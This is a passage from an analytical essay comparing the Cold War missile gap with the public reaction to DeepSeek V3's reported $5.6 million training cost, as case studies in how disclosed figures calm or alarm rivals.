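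The Soviet Union kept the number of its missiles secret while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning them out like sausages. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. An estimate from early that year projected 35 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1960 and 140 to 200 by the middle of 1961. A small group of analysts contradicted the estimate in spring 1960, concluding that the test centre at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site.

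The first successful American spy satellite returned photographs in August 1960. The US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. By this count, the earlier projection had been about 6 to 20 times too high. Even the new estimate was probably too high, since historians usually say the Soviet Union had deployed only four ICBMs outside its test centre.

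By then the gap had influenced an election and a budget. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on it in 1960, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for more missiles. The correction ended the talk of a gap, but the build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States had a thousand Minuteman missiles.

Some historians attribute the build-up to domestic politics and to the Air Force's interest in high estimates of Soviet strength, which supported its requests for missiles. If they are right, better information in 1958 might have changed the arguments more than the spending. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) maintains that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it. It attributes the crisis to the effect that Soviet successes in missiles and spaceflight had on everyone from analysts to the public. The agency had a reason to prefer this account, since its own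 estimates were being criticised.

Soviet secrecy hid weakness in this case, as British secrecy had between the wars. An honest declaration of a handful of missiles might have calmed Washington, but it would have shown how little Khrushchev had behind his threats. Roswell Gilpatric, a senior American defence official, exposed this weakness in October 1961 by announcing that the United States was far ahead. Some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the next year, as a cheap way to make up part of the difference. Others put more weight on his wish to protect Cuba from an American invasion. If the first group is right, the accurate count that reassured Americans also made Khrushchev more willing to take risks.

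### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024 with a technical report that disclosed much of what a training-run declaration would contain. The company had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls. The report priced the work at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

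| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

An outsider can check these figures against each other. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the approximation C = 6ND, where N is the 37 billion active parameters and D is the 14.8 trillion training tokens. Dividing this by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. That is 35% of an H800's 16-bit peak, which is ordinary, or 17% of its 8-bit peak. The 8-bit comparison is fairer because DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit. A rate of 17% is low for a large run, but slower connections may explain some of the shortfall, and the formula leaves out part of the computation. With 2,048 chips,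 pre-training would have taken 54 days.

The numbers are therefore consistent, and a secret stock of chips isn't needed to explain them. They don't prove that the run happened as described, since a company could invent consistent figures. But the claim isn't extraordinary, as the outside estimate for GPT-4 is about six times as much compute. The V3 run that caused such alarm was also too small for European and American reporting rules to cover, falling well below their thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

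DeepSeek's report states that the $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI estimated that final runs made up 9.6% to 22.6% of research compute spending at three other developers. At those rates, DeepSeek would have spent $25 million to $58 million on research compute in total, including V3's final run. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, but that isn't the cost of V3 either, because the company could use the same servers for many models and for its customers.

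For almost a month few people outside the industry paid attention to the $5.6 million figure. Then, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and its app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Commentators began to quote it as the cost of R1, or as everything DeepSeek had spent to catch up with OpenAI. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered.

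Investors seem to have reasoned that if a good model cost so little, developers would need far fewer chips. The comparison was wrong because it set the cost of one company's final training run against other companies' entire budgets. Amodei wrote that month that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3's cost was roughly in line with how quickly costs had been falling. The conclusion about chips was also wrong. A week after the fall, Alphabet announced that it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, and by July Nvidia was worth $4 trillion.

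The misreading can't account for the whole fall, though. R1 was a strong model, DeepSeek charged little for it, and anyone could download the weights. An investor who understood the $5.6 million figure correctly could still have decided that American companies had a smaller lead, and less power to set prices, than their valuations implied.

In Washington, President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off AI trade and research with China, and members of the House proposed banning DeepSeek's app from government devices. Some people took V3 as proof that export controls had failed, but Amodei concluded that the controls mattered more now that Chinese developers were close. In April the administration began requiring licences for exports to China of the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls.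 Officials had been considering this before R1 came out, so DeepSeek may have affected the timing more than the decision. That summer, the government agreed to let sales resume.

### When accurate figures reassure

The American estimate of September 1961 is the clearest example of accurate information calming a fear, and the United States had collected that information itself. In 1909 Tirpitz gave Britain accurate delivery dates for his ships, but only after foreigners had caught him ordering ships early, and Britain had no way to check the dates. A declaration would be more likely than his to calm fears if it came before any suspicion arose and the recipient could compare it with its own evidence.

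DeepSeek's experience suggests a different problem. Readers misunderstood what its numbers measured, and checking the numbers wouldn't have corrected that. The report warned that some costs were excluded, but people repeated the number without the warning. Giving the company's total research compute beside the figure for the final run might have worked better, though it would have revealed more about the company's budget.

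The cases fit the race models only loosely. Britain in 1909 and Washington in 2025 both reacted strongly to signs that a rival was close, as the models would predict. But the models describe rivals cutting corners on safety, and in these cases the measurable response was more ships, more missiles or tighter export controls.

Four cases are too few to show whether disclosure usually calms or alarms rivals, and these four aren't a fair sample because they are famous for their dramatic outcomes. If two governments exchanged building plans for ten years and nothing followed, few historians would write about it. A better test would compare all such exchanges, including the uneventful ones, with similar rivalries in which neither side disclosed anything.

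Each case also had other causes, and their effects can't be separated from those of publishing or hiding. Japan was at war in China when it refused to answer, Sputnik would have frightened Americans whatever the missile count, and DeepSeek's figures might have drawn little attention if R1 had been a poor model. The rivals in the first three cases were governments buying weapons over several years. DeepSeek is the only AI developer among the four, and it published its figures voluntarily, to everyone at once, after the run was over. None of the four cases involved a developer confidentially declaring a training run to a rival government before the run began.
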